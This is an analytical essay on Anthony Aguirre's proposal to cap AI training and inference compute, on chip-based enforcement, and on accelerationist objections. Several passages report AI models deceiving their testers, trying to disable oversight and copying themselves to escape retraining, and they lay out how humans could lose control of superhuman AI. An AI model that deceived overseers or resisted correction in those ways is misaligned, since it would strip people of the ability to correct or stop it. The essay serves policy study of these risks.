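# Anthony Aguirre's "Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future" and the accelerationist case against it

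## What does the essay argue, and who are its opponents?

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), a 62-page essay on AI policy, argues that humanity should not build AI that outperforms people across the board, and that governments should prevent it with hard legal limits on computation. Aguirre is a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. He wrote the essay in his own name, though he describes its views as compatible with the institute's.

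In March 2023 the institute had made a milder proposal, calling in an open letter for every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak were among more than 1,100 early signatories. They wanted the pause to be "verifiable" and wanted governments to impose one if the labs refused, but Fortune (2023) pointed out that week that they had not explained how the verification would work. In his essay, published eight months later, Aguirre proposes a halt with no fixed end date and tries to explain how it could be verified.

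Aguirre has published four versions of the essay. Version 1 came out in November 2023 as *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, followed by version 2 in February 2024, version 3 in September 2024, and version 4, which has the current title, in March 2025. The abstract now online is from version 4, so readers who look up the 2023 paper see the 2025 wording. Aguirre wrote of "superhuman general-purpose AI" in version 1 but mostly uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in version 4. The "Gate" is his name for the line between today's AI and AI that outperforms people generally, and closing it means not crossing that line.

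*Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. *Training* builds a model by gradually adjusting up to trillions of numerical weights to improve the model's score on its data. *Inference* is running the finished model to get outputs. Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, and measure speed in operations per second (FLOP/s). GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, by the estimate Aguirre uses. He writes that if everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break, they would need around a billion years to match the training run of a model roughly that size.

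Aguirre wants to cap both the total compute used to train a system and the speed at which it runs, because capability tends to rise with compute. For a given design, more training compute reliably improves a model's measured performance. Since the "reasoning" models of late 2024, letting a trained model compute for longer on a hard question has also helped.

AGI has many definitions, and version 4 of the essay uses a demanding one. A system must combine high autonomy (acting without much supervision), high generality (working across many kinds of task) and high intelligence (doing them well), enough to match top human experts at essentially all cognitive work. A chess program is intelligent but not general, so it doesn't qualify. No single person would qualify either, and Aguirre compares such a system to a large group of top experts combined. *Superintelligence* is anything well beyond that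 level.

### The six steps

The argument for closing the Gate goes like this:

1. AI that outperforms people generally is near.
2. Systems past that threshold are profoundly risky, and people would probably lose control of them.
3. AI short of the threshold can provide most of the benefits.
4. The rest of the benefits can wait.
5. The risks that remain on this side of the threshold are manageable.
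6. A halt is feasible, since the most capable systems need quantities of compute that governments can find and limit.

Aguirre doesn't support all of these claims equally. To show that the threshold is near, he offers test results and a forecast. GPT-4 scored close to random guessing on a set of graduate-level science questions, while OpenAI's o1-preview scored at expert level. He then lists the abilities in which AI still fell short of human experts and guesses how each gap will close. He gives planning a 10% chance of reaching human level through more scale alone, 85% through techniques that researchers already have, and 5% through something new. For agency, the ability to act in pursuit of goals, he gives 5%, 90% and 5%. Sentience is the only ability he thinks will mostly depend on new ideas, and he doesn't think AGI requires it. The percentages are one physicist's judgment, and he presents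 them that way. Still, newer models have scored well above the results he cited in early 2025, and a critic who disputes that the threshold is near now has to explain why progress would stop just short of it.

The steps about benefits have much less support. Aguirre lists the benefits that the builders of superintelligence hope for. He treats cures for disease, an end to ageing and new energy sources such as fusion as close to pure gains. He sees nanotechnology, designer organisms and mind uploading as both useful and dangerous, and would not want them to arrive overnight. He grants that the question is whether having the cures sooner makes up for the risk. He answers that AI tools can do most of the work of achieving these benefits and that people can wait for the rest, which is partly a forecast about tools and partly a value judgment. He does not estimate how many lives might be lost by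 waiting, and an opponent could give those lives more weight without making a logical error.

The claim that the remaining risks are manageable is in tension with another part of the essay. Aguirre lists twelve ways in which AGI could damage society, including mass unemployment, surveillance, the concentration of wealth and power in a few firms, and a flood of fake media. He sees a serious problem wherever very capable, autonomous AI would allow the harm on a new scale, somebody stands to gain from it, and no existing institution would stop it. But he also writes that many of these harms are already happening through existing systems. Closing the Gate would then leave them at their present size, and probably let them grow for a while. His defence is that weaker AI gives institutions time to adapt, and that a world already full of clever, wilful people is more or less governable. That hope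 is reasonable, but he supports it much less fully than his case for the danger beyond the Gate.

### How control would be lost

Most of the argumentative effort goes into the claim that people would lose control, and here the reasoning comes in stages.

The argument begins with competition. Today's AI products mostly make workers more productive, but a company with AGI could sell a replacement for them, and labour accounts for a substantial part of a world economy worth roughly $100 trillion a year. Governments fear that a rival will get AGI first and take a military lead that nobody can close. No company or government wants to stop alone. AI also speeds up its own development, through feedback loops that Aguirre groups by speed. Success attracts money for better hardware over years. Researchers using AI produce a new model in one or two years. AI generates training data for its successors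 within months, and writes tools for its own use within days or weeks. In March 2025 he classed fully autonomous self-improvement as not yet possible. He concludes that there is no reason for AI progress to stop at a human level, because the pressures that drove it there would continue. This stage of the argument is the best supported, since the investment is public and the labs openly use their models to build the next ones.

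Aguirre's next concern is loyalty. Developers can reward a system for good behaviour, but he argues that nobody knows how to make it care about what people want, or how to tell whether it really cares or is only acting. He compares such a system to a high-functioning psychopath, who understands what others consider right and can act accordingly when it pays off. He also expects trouble on theoretical grounds, because a capable agent with almost any goal, even "reduce pollution", will do better at it with more resources, more influence and nobody able to switch it off. Writers on AI safety call these *instrumental* goals. Aguirre also points to evaluations in which existing models deceived their testers, tried to disable oversight or copied themselves elsewhere to escape retraining.

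That evidence deserves weight because what used to be a prediction has now been observed. But testers set up the circumstances to see whether the models would do these things, so the results are good evidence that ordinary training does not remove the tendency and weak evidence about how often a stronger system would act on it unprompted. "Nobody knows how" also describes the state of research at a given date. The labs plan to change that by having each generation of AI help align the next. Aguirre thinks this plan assumes what it has to establish, that the helper is already trustworthy.

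Even if AI systems could be made loyal, someone would still have to decide whom they should be loyal to. A perfectly obedient system will help its owner do terrible things, while one that cares about humanity at large will sometimes refuse its owner, as ChatGPT does when a user asks for help mixing a poison. Aguirre points out that even when such a refusal is welcome, the machine is already disobeying someone. A far more capable machine would also refuse on matters where its makers disagree with it.

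The conflict is real, and Aguirre shows it without any speculative premise, but it falls short of "loss of control". People may still be able to shut down, retrain or replace a system that disobeys an order, and that is most of what we mean by control over an employee or a civil servant. Aguirre concedes in a note that a disobedient AI might pose relatively minor risks as long as it can still be shut down. He therefore needs his earlier argument about instrumental goals to show that shutdown would fail.

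Aguirre argues that even a perfectly obedient AGI would be dangerous. If one country held an AGI powerful enough to decide conflicts, every other country would see a threat to its existence. He expects sabotage of training runs first, then attacks on chip factories, and perhaps a war between nuclear powers. He says that no institution today could house such a project "without inviting immediate attack", and claims that no human party can win the race. This is a forecast of how governments would behave, and the precedents are mixed. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but the United States considered striking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it. Before attacking, rivals would have to notice the breakthrough, believe in it, and judge an attack less dangerous than coming second.

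People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. A chief executive whose competitors take advice from AGI will take it too, and because the advice will be consistently good, the job will eventually consist of clicking "yes, go ahead". Aguirre thinks this loss of control is nearly certain with superintelligence, and compares a person commanding one to a fern in charge of General Motors. He cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, a result from cybernetics which he takes to mean, roughly, that a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the controlled system has degrees of freedom. He says the conclusion "approaches a mathematical fact", but admits in a note that the formal results have had less scrutiny than ordinary mathematics. The law supports his conclusion less than it seems to, because a controller only needs enough variety to hold steady the outcomes that matter, which may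 be few. Drivers steer cars without tracking the molecules in the engine. Aguirre and his opponents disagree about whether people could hold human survival and self-government steady in this way.

Aguirre allows that AGI might go well if many parties built it carefully, under an agreement, and kept it from developing into superintelligence. His objection to building it is based on the present race between companies and states, and would be weaker if that race ended.

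### The opponents

No accelerationist or supporter of an AI race appears to have answered the essay by name. They have instead objected to the pause letter, government regulation of AI, or slowing down in general. Some, but not all, of those objections also apply to a cap on compute.

The most radical opposition comes from *effective accelerationism*, or e/acc. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist like Aguirre, announced it on Twitter in May 2022 under the name Beff Jezos, in a post that The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes as rather grand. Two months later, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter driven by outside energy can organise itself, and infer that the universe favours forms of life and intelligence that capture more free energy. They see markets as a kind of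 intelligence that finds and uses this energy, and believe accelerationists have a duty to help the process along.

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* makes two claims that bear directly on Aguirre's argument. The first is that top-down control fails because regulators work from bad information and crude models of a chaotic system, and make civilisation less able to adapt when they suppress variety. The second is that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so keeping the future human is not a goal. Verdon has separately put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero", according to Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, a hostile but detailed account. Many accelerationists add that if a dangerous AGI did appear, the best defence would be a large number of good ones.

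The physics does not support the ethical conclusion, because we cannot infer what people ought to do from what the universe tends to do. Truthdig makes this objection and adds that England's theory is speculative and does not cover companies. The argument about control is better, and it is close to Aguirre's own. Both men hold that people cannot steer a system much more complex than their understanding of it. Verdon concludes that governments should stop trying to manage the economy, while Aguirre concludes that people should never build a superintelligence. Aguirre also shares the view that capitalism runs itself and that nobody can turn it off, but he doesn't welcome this.

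The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought a simpler version of the accelerationist case to a much larger audience. He published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023, a month before version 1 of Aguirre's essay. Fortune (2023) quoted its claim that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and 404 Media quoted the next sentence, in which he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Andreessen is attacking the idea that AI's remaining benefits can wait. His objection applies to Aguirre's proposal only if the life-saving AI lies beyond the Gate, since Aguirre would leave today's medical systems alone. Andreessen also had political access that Verdon lacked. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to him, and that he was due to attend Schumer's next AI forum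 a week later.

Supporters of a race form a separate camp, strongest in Washington, and need not be optimists. They believe China will build AGI whether or not America does. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its leading recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. Aguirre complains that the commissioners gave surprisingly little justification for it. He also accuses companies of using the argument when it suits them, citing Meta, which invoked American leadership while releasing its strongest models for anyone to download, including rivals. That complaint may be fair to Meta, but it doesn't answer a defence official who sincerely believes that a halt would bind only the countries that kept their word.

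Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, is harder to classify. He differs from Verdon and Andreessen in that he expects superintelligence and takes some of its risks seriously, but he too opposes a ban. More evidence that AGI is dangerous will not do much to persuade him, because his doubts are about what exactly a law would forbid and how much power someone would need to enforce it.

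## Would a limit on computation keep AI below the line?

Aguirre wants a law that would cap the total computation behind an AI system's output at 10^27 FLOP and the speed at which the system runs at 10^20 FLOP/s. Governments could later raise or lower these initial limits.

Limits on capability or risk would be closer to what Aguirre cares about, but he expects them to be hard to define and apply. Compute is easier to limit because an auditor can count it, and it tracks the ability of general-purpose models fairly well. Large amounts of it also require specialised chips, nearly all of which are made by TSMC, using machines that only ASML knows how to build. Aguirre compares bulk compute to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce.

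The measure works much less well for narrow systems. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, took about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute and is superhuman at its one task. That suits Aguirre, who wants to leave such tools alone. It also means that a FLOP count is a poor guide to ability unless the systems compared are of the same general kind.

### How the numbers moved

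In early versions of the essay, Aguirre put the line near 10^25 FLOP of training compute, about what OpenAI used for GPT-4, and 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s of running speed. He suggested that 10^25 might separate AI that competes with people from AI that surpasses them, but he wrote the legal limits as N and M, without giving numbers. Version 3, from September 2024, keeps the same line. Companies would have to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and clusters capable of 10^16 FLOP/s would need regular permission to keep computing. By then, he was already describing current systems as using up to ten times the 10^25 FLOP threshold in training.

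Version 4 sets the present limits, 10^27 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s, and keeps 10^25 FLOP only as a level above which companies must report. The training limit therefore rose a hundredfold in six months. Aguirre notes that the new limit exceeds the computation used to train any system then in existence, and that better knowledge might justify a different one. A sceptic can fairly reply that the limit rose because models had grown. Labs passed 10^25 FLOP without producing anything generally superhuman, which counts against a natural boundary at that number but not against one elsewhere.

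The speed limit rose at least ten-thousandfold, but the old and new figures measure slightly different things. Aguirre got the old one by multiplying the 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP that GPT-4 needed for each token (a word or part of a word) by about seven tokens a second, the rate that keeps up with human thought. The result, a few times 10^15 FLOP/s, is the speed at which one network must compute to write at that rate without reasoning first. The new figure matches his estimate for o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. He thinks o3 used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in the ARC-AGI test, and a competent person needs 10 to 100 seconds per puzzle. Matching that person's speed would take about 10^20 FLOP/s.

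The same legal limit on computing speed therefore allows very different systems. Aguirre reports that a later model about as good as GPT-4 could write at human speed on as little as 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s. A system at the limit could run more than 300,000 copies of that model writing at human speed, or one copy of o3 solving puzzles at human speed.

### What counts towards the limit

Measuring the compute behind an output would mean tracing every calculation that could have changed it, including those used to train the model and prepare its data. If some of the data came from another AI, the tracing would continue into that AI's training. It would stop wherever a person had significantly changed the input.

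Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, adds to the original model's total. A distilled model, a smaller one that learns from the outputs of a larger one, has a total that includes the larger one's. If a lab spent 5 × 10^26 FLOP on a large model and 10^25 FLOP on a small copy, the copy would count as 5.1 × 10^26. Without this rule, a lab could sell a giant model's abilities in a small model that appeared to comply with the limit. Rejected trial models do not count.

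That last rule depends on a person doing the rejecting. If a researcher picks the best of fifty trials, only that trial counts toward the total, but if an AI system picks, all fifty seem to count because the rejected results affected the choice. As labs hand more of their research to AI, identical models could have very different totals. Lawyers would also dispute what makes a human change "significant".

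A cluster running at the speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s would reach the cap of 10^27 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. By Aguirre's conversion, that cluster would have around 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The cap covers all the computation behind an output, including both training and running the model. A model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train could therefore work on one continuous problem at the speed limit for about 58 days before reaching the cap.

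### Liability and the five tiers

Aguirre intends the caps to stop superintelligence and does not expect them to prevent AGI. He calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and says a cap would have to be "quite low" to stop an AGI capable of serious harm. For AGI, he relies on liability at first and licensing later.

Under Aguirre's liability scheme, building or running a system that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent would count as an abnormally dangerous activity, as handling explosives does. Liability would be *strict*, so a victim would not have to prove that anyone was careless, and *joint and several*, so any company responsible for the system could have to pay the full damages. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and would face criminal penalties in the worst cases. Judges could also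 order a company to stop. A developer would face only ordinary fault-based liability if it showed that its system was weak, narrow, passive or guaranteed to be controllable, or that it used no more than a tenth of the compute the caps allow.

The licensing system sorts AI into five tiers:

| Tier | What puts a system there | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
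| 1 | Strong in one of them | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; may need an approved safety case |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing limited risk, with a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | Above 10^27 FLOP or 10^20 FLOP/s | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap | Prohibited likewise |

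A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. In Aguirre's examples, GPT-4 is strong only in generality and AlphaFold only in intelligence, while o3 reaches expert level and is also plainly general. Today's coding agents probably belong in tier 3, since they carry out long tasks with little supervision. They are in heavy use. OpenAI researchers' spending on them roughly doubled every month in autumn 2026, according to *Data Insights*, a series from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Tier 3 would therefore apply to products that companies already sell and depend on.

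Liability can usefully change a company's behaviour before any regulator has written a detailed standard. It deters less well when the possible harm exceeds everything the company owns, and Aguirre agrees that regulation must eventually take over. The exemption for small amounts of compute is a weaker part of the proposal because it would cover any model under 10^26 FLOP, however capable, and models of a given size keep getting better.

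### A fixed cap loosens every year

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. She was criticising the thresholds at which American and European rules imposed extra duties on developers, not a ban, and she is not an accelerationist. But her argument also applies to a ban, and it gives accelerationists a concrete example for their complaint that regulators work from crude models.

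Aguirre concedes much of this. He cites a finding that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and writes that if the same held for the most capable AI, a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long". That rate is equivalent to a halving every nine months, which *Algorithmic progress in language models* quotes from an earlier study. Language models have improved slightly faster. Epoch AI found that the compute they need to predict text equally well fell by a factor of about three each year, according to Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025).

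Governments would have to lower the cap at the same rate to keep capability constant. If progress is 2.5-fold a year, they would have to divide the cap by about 15.6 over three years.

| Years after the cap begins | Cap needed if methods improve 2.5-fold a year | Cap needed if they improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| 1 | 4.0 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
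| 3 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |

After about four years, the legal maximum would be close to the amount of computation OpenAI used for GPT-4. If governments left the compute exemption from strict liability at 10^26 FLOP, after two and a half years it would cover models as capable as those the cap was meant to forbid.

These rates might overstate how fast methods would improve under a cap. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique saves a tenth of the effort at 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. A lab that could not scale up would miss any gains that appear only in still larger runs. Davidson asked whether AI could rapidly improve its own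 software without more hardware, and he concluded that this effect would probably slow it slightly. The effect would also make a cap slightly more effective, but would help less if governments started the cap at 10^27 FLOP, where labs could already use most of the large-scale techniques.

### Gains from later training and longer reasoning

Developers train a modern model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for solving problems and behaving as its makers want. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. On the graduate-level science questions that Aguirre uses to show how near the threshold is,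 GPT-4o scored 56% and o3 88%.

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining results barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress came from the later stages of training and from reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports this from outside OpenAI. It finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models.

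This is a bigger problem for a limit on pretraining than for Aguirre's proposal. His total includes reinforcement learning, and his speed limit covers long reasoning and teams of agents, since the compute of every model that contributes to an answer counts. In version 3 he had applied the speed limit to a single network and admitted that many networks, properly connected, might get round it. The 2025 rules fix that on paper, but the speed limit still allows a lot of computation. AGI, as he defines it, resembles a large group of top experts working together, and a very large group of nearly expert models fits under 10^20 FLOP/s.

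The amount of AI work possible under a fixed limit also grows over time. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Cheaper chips and lower prices explain part of that, so the fall in FLOP must be smaller. But hardware is also improving in ways that a FLOP count doesn't measure. Epoch AI also estimates that in the year to mid-2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The same arithmetic speed therefore supported almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. These are worldwide totals, and a single system might gain more or less. At the worldwide rate, governments would have to cut the speed limit by over 40% a year to hold agent work steady, before allowing for any improvement in the models.

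Newer evidence suggests that pretraining has sped up as well. OpenAI tested 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code and published the results in November 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the results for the evaluation organisation METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the logarithmic measure of prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

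A cap would have prevented this acceleration if more compute caused it, but if better methods did, a fixed cap would stop working sooner than the table above implies. The published data do not show which was the cause. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used larger clusters that were already available. That would explain the timing without a lasting change in the rate of discovery. The measurement is also uncertain because OpenAI's test sample was small. METR has since noted that two broader capability indices show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news report. The acceleration is a reason to distrust any fixed schedule for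 lowering the cap, but it does not provide enough evidence to set a new one.

### Has anyone crossed 10^27 FLOP?

Judging by published estimates, the proposed cap on computation would not keep AI below the line. The largest training run known to Epoch AI as of July 2026 was for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the cap. So on the public record, expert-level scientific reasoning and the first useful coding agents emerged under the cap.

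The newest models have probably exceeded the proposed training limit of 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have passed 10^27 FLOP around the end of 2025 and would now be near 5 × 10^27. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, with the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips, could perform 10^27 FLOP in about 17 days at full speed, or perhaps two months at the efficiency that real training runs achieve. Companies seldom disclose their training compute, so the claim that models have passed the limit is an inference.

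The cap has a problem whether the newest models are above or below it. If they are above it, adopting it now would mean withdrawing systems that people already use, and Aguirre warns that a deployed system is exceedingly difficult to roll back. If they are below it, the cap would have permitted everything built so far, including the systems that produced the mathematical results of 2026.

The argument for having some cap is stronger than the argument for this particular one. Compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, so effective compute, meaning the compute a lab would have needed to get the same results with the old methods, grows about fifteenfold a year. Once the largest labs reached a fixed cap, their compute would stop growing, and their effective compute would grow at most threefold a year. That would slow progress greatly without halting it, and Aguirre presents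 the caps partly as a way to gain time.

### Who would know how far to lower it?

To turn the slowdown into a halt, Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limit as algorithms improve. He also accepts that compute might one day become largely irrelevant, in which case governments would need rules based on capability or risk, which he chose a compute limit to avoid. A cap set in March 2025 and lowered at the rates in the table would now be between 1.5 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 was legal when xAI trained it but would be well over the limit today. Each reduction would outlaw models that companies had built lawfully and customers relied on, and the agency would face the same dispute every year.

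It would also need to know how quickly methods were improving, and the companies under the cap hold most of that information. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist proposes one way to share it (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that developers should use pretraining loss as a common measure for safety standards. Anthropic's chief science officer describes the plan in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Each lab would commit not to go below an agreed loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This limit would automatically account for better pretraining methods, which a FLOP cap does not. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase prefers loss to compute because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

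But as Kaplan points out, loss leaves out reinforcement learning, and a lab at its limit would have a strong incentive to do more of it. Loss also varies with the test data and with how a model divides text into tokens, so an inspector could not easily compare two companies, whereas a FLOP is much the same in every data centre. The sensible approach is to enforce a limit in FLOP and use loss and capability tests to set it. That would require companies to give regulators regular measurements of their best unreleased models, which is much more intrusive than counting the computation their chips perform.

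## Could the limit be enforced, and at what cost to freedom?

Aguirre wants AI chips to count their own computation, and he wants someone to be able to refuse them more. In an appendix to the 2025 version he describes one way for governments to get there, in four stages:

1. The US executive branch, citing national security, asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed the cap. The request covers every company that is based in the US, does business there or uses American-made chips. Washington urges other countries to follow and says it may lift its own pause if they refuse.
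2. Within about a year, companies operating in the US have to register every training run above a hundredth of the cap. Chip makers add controls so that any tightly connected cluster above a hundredth of the speed limit needs regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The governor tells a US agency how much computation the chips have done, and the agency can compare that with the register.
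3. The US, China and any other country that makes advanced chips sign an agreement and create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Members put the same requirements on their own chip makers and use export controls to keep the best chips from countries that stay out.
4. The chips report directly to the international agency. It agrees limits with the member states, which give them legal force, and it can later raise or lower them.

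In the 2024 version, he added that users would need the agency's permission to run each block of computation, and that the agency could enforce the limit by refusing.

Aguirre's plan would require permission starting at 10^18 FLOP/s. He equates that with roughly 1,000 H100 chips, or about 100 of the newest Nvidia chips of early 2025, which cost around $5 million. A top gaming card has about one three-thousandth of that speed, so home users would notice nothing, but many universities and mid-sized companies can afford a $5 million cluster. His claim that the plan affects only a few major companies is true of chipmakers but less true of the firms that use the chips. He also cites a finding that the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30% a year. At that rate, the same cluster would cost about $140,000 after ten years, and he concedes that the amount of hardware needed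 for powerful AI could become "uncomfortably small".

### How a chip could enforce a limit

Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key that the chip's owner could not read. The chip would use the key to sign messages, which would prove that they came from that chip.

A station can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and nothing travels faster, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow network can make the chip seem farther away but never nearer, and using several stations can narrow down its location.

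The governor meters use by issuing a licence for a set amount of computation. When the chip has used it up, it stops until a new licence arrives, so the governor can switch off a cluster by withholding new licences. Chips could also be designed to connect only to chips on an approved list. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data very quickly, and the list would prevent an owner from joining many small clusters into a large one.

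Aguirre points out that similar controls are already in use. Apple can lock a stolen phone remotely, and Intel and IBM sell processors with capacity that customers unlock later. He says that current AI chips have the hardware for a first version of these controls, and that software updates could meet many of the requirements, though a robust system would need new chip designs. The phone comparison makes this look easier than it is, because an AI chip's lock might have to hold against the chip's legal owner rather than a thief, and that owner could be a government with its own laboratories.

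Building controls into chips is practical only because the supply chain is narrow. It depends on ASML, TSMC and a handful of chip designers, chiefly Nvidia, AMD and Google. A government that can compel those companies can put controls into almost all new chips, whoever buys them. The US could do this more easily through Nvidia's designs than through the "American-made" condition in the first stage, since TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan.

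Nvidia has opposed American proposals to build remote shutdown or tracking into its chips. In an August 2025 post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that any built-in way to disable a chip is a weakness that attackers will look for. He rejected the comparison with phones that can be tracked or disabled remotely, because their owners choose to turn those features on. Nvidia has a commercial interest in making this argument, but the security concern stands regardless, because a system that can stop every large AI cluster in the world also gives attackers a single target.

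### Who would hold the switch?

Aguirre expects complaints about privacy and surveillance. He replies that the governor would need only reports of how much the chips compute (telemetry), with no access to the data or the models. Outsiders could inspect the reporting software to confirm that it records nothing else.

That reply works for the compute caps but not for the rest of his proposal. The audits in his licensing tiers include "white-box" tests, in which auditors examine the inside of the model, and his accounting rules involve tracing the training data. Someone who objects to official inspection of AI models would still have a reason to object to the proposal as a whole, even if the chips reported only totals.

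The government's leverage over labs is a more serious worry than spying. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, has objected to White House vetting of AI models before release. It argues that when government approval is the only obstacle to a lab's revenue, officials can extract concessions, and a safety check can become a tool for restricting speech. The institute was writing about models, not chips, but its argument applies with more force to an official who must continually renew permission to use chips, because that official could threaten a lab every week instead of once per model.

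Aguirre admits that at the national level his scheme "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation". He considers it much safer than an alternative some people were starting to advocate, in which governments and leading AI companies would merge and the most powerful AI would be nationalised. He is right that a government that can only ration computing has less power than one that owns the best models. But this argument will persuade only readers who expect one or the other. An accelerationist wants neither, and a government that controls the chips is well placed to demand the models later.

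Aguirre's safeguard is to divide the power among several governors. By default the company that sells the chips would be the governor, but a chip could instead require signatures from N of M different governors. With five governors and N set at five, any one of them can shut a cluster down. With N at three, it takes three refusals to stop a cluster, but three governors can also let a dangerous run go ahead over the objections of the other two. In general, M − N + 1 refusals are enough to block. For a given number of governors, a higher N therefore protects the world better from a lax majority but protects users less from a rogue governor.

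Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and a self-described techno-optimist, suggested a different safeguard in *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025). He would start with legal liability for AI harms. If he became convinced that liability was not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one without military ties, to keep running; consumer hardware would be exempt. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the three bodies could not keep one company's cluster running while stopping another's.

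Buterin's design, which was not a response to Aguirre, removes most of the leverage that the James Madison Institute fears, because nobody can use an all-or-nothing switch to punish a single lab. But the switch also cannot enforce a cap, because the three bodies would have to stop every legal training run to stop one illegal one. Aguirre wants a permanent limit on particular runs, so someone must be able to refuse one user while permitting another, and that is the power open to abuse.

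An international agency with this power would be new. The IAEA can inspect a centrifuge and report what it finds, but the centrifuge can keep running without the agency's permission. Dean Ball questions how much power someone would need to enforce a ban, and that concern is hard to dismiss here. Aguirre answers that sovereign countries could enforce the agreed rules themselves, as they do under many treaties. That would spread the power more widely, but it would require trusting each government to police its own companies. He weakens this answer by also endorsing *A Narrow Path*, a rival plan that would put all frontier AI development under one international body, though he prefers his own version, partly because it needs less political will.

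### Models that people have already downloaded

Chip controls can stop a company from training a new model, but they can't recall one whose weights are already public. Aguirre accepts that any capability developers create will probably spread, because AI is useful software, and that users can strip the safety measures from an open model. He would therefore not exempt open models from his safety rules.

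For models already in circulation, the controls would limit only how many copies someone could run together. One top gaming card can run a model about as good as GPT-4 at human writing speed, and an owner could run over 3,000 copies on a cluster just below the threshold for needing permission. Aguirre can accept this if those models are on the safe side of the Gate. If developers release the weights of a dangerous model before the controls exist, the plan has no remedy, which is a good argument for acting early if at all.

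### Power over American companies

In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly it can stop an American AI company without any special chips. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to thirty days before release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre noted that the order expressly created no licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the courts would quickly block compulsory permits that had no basis in existing law.

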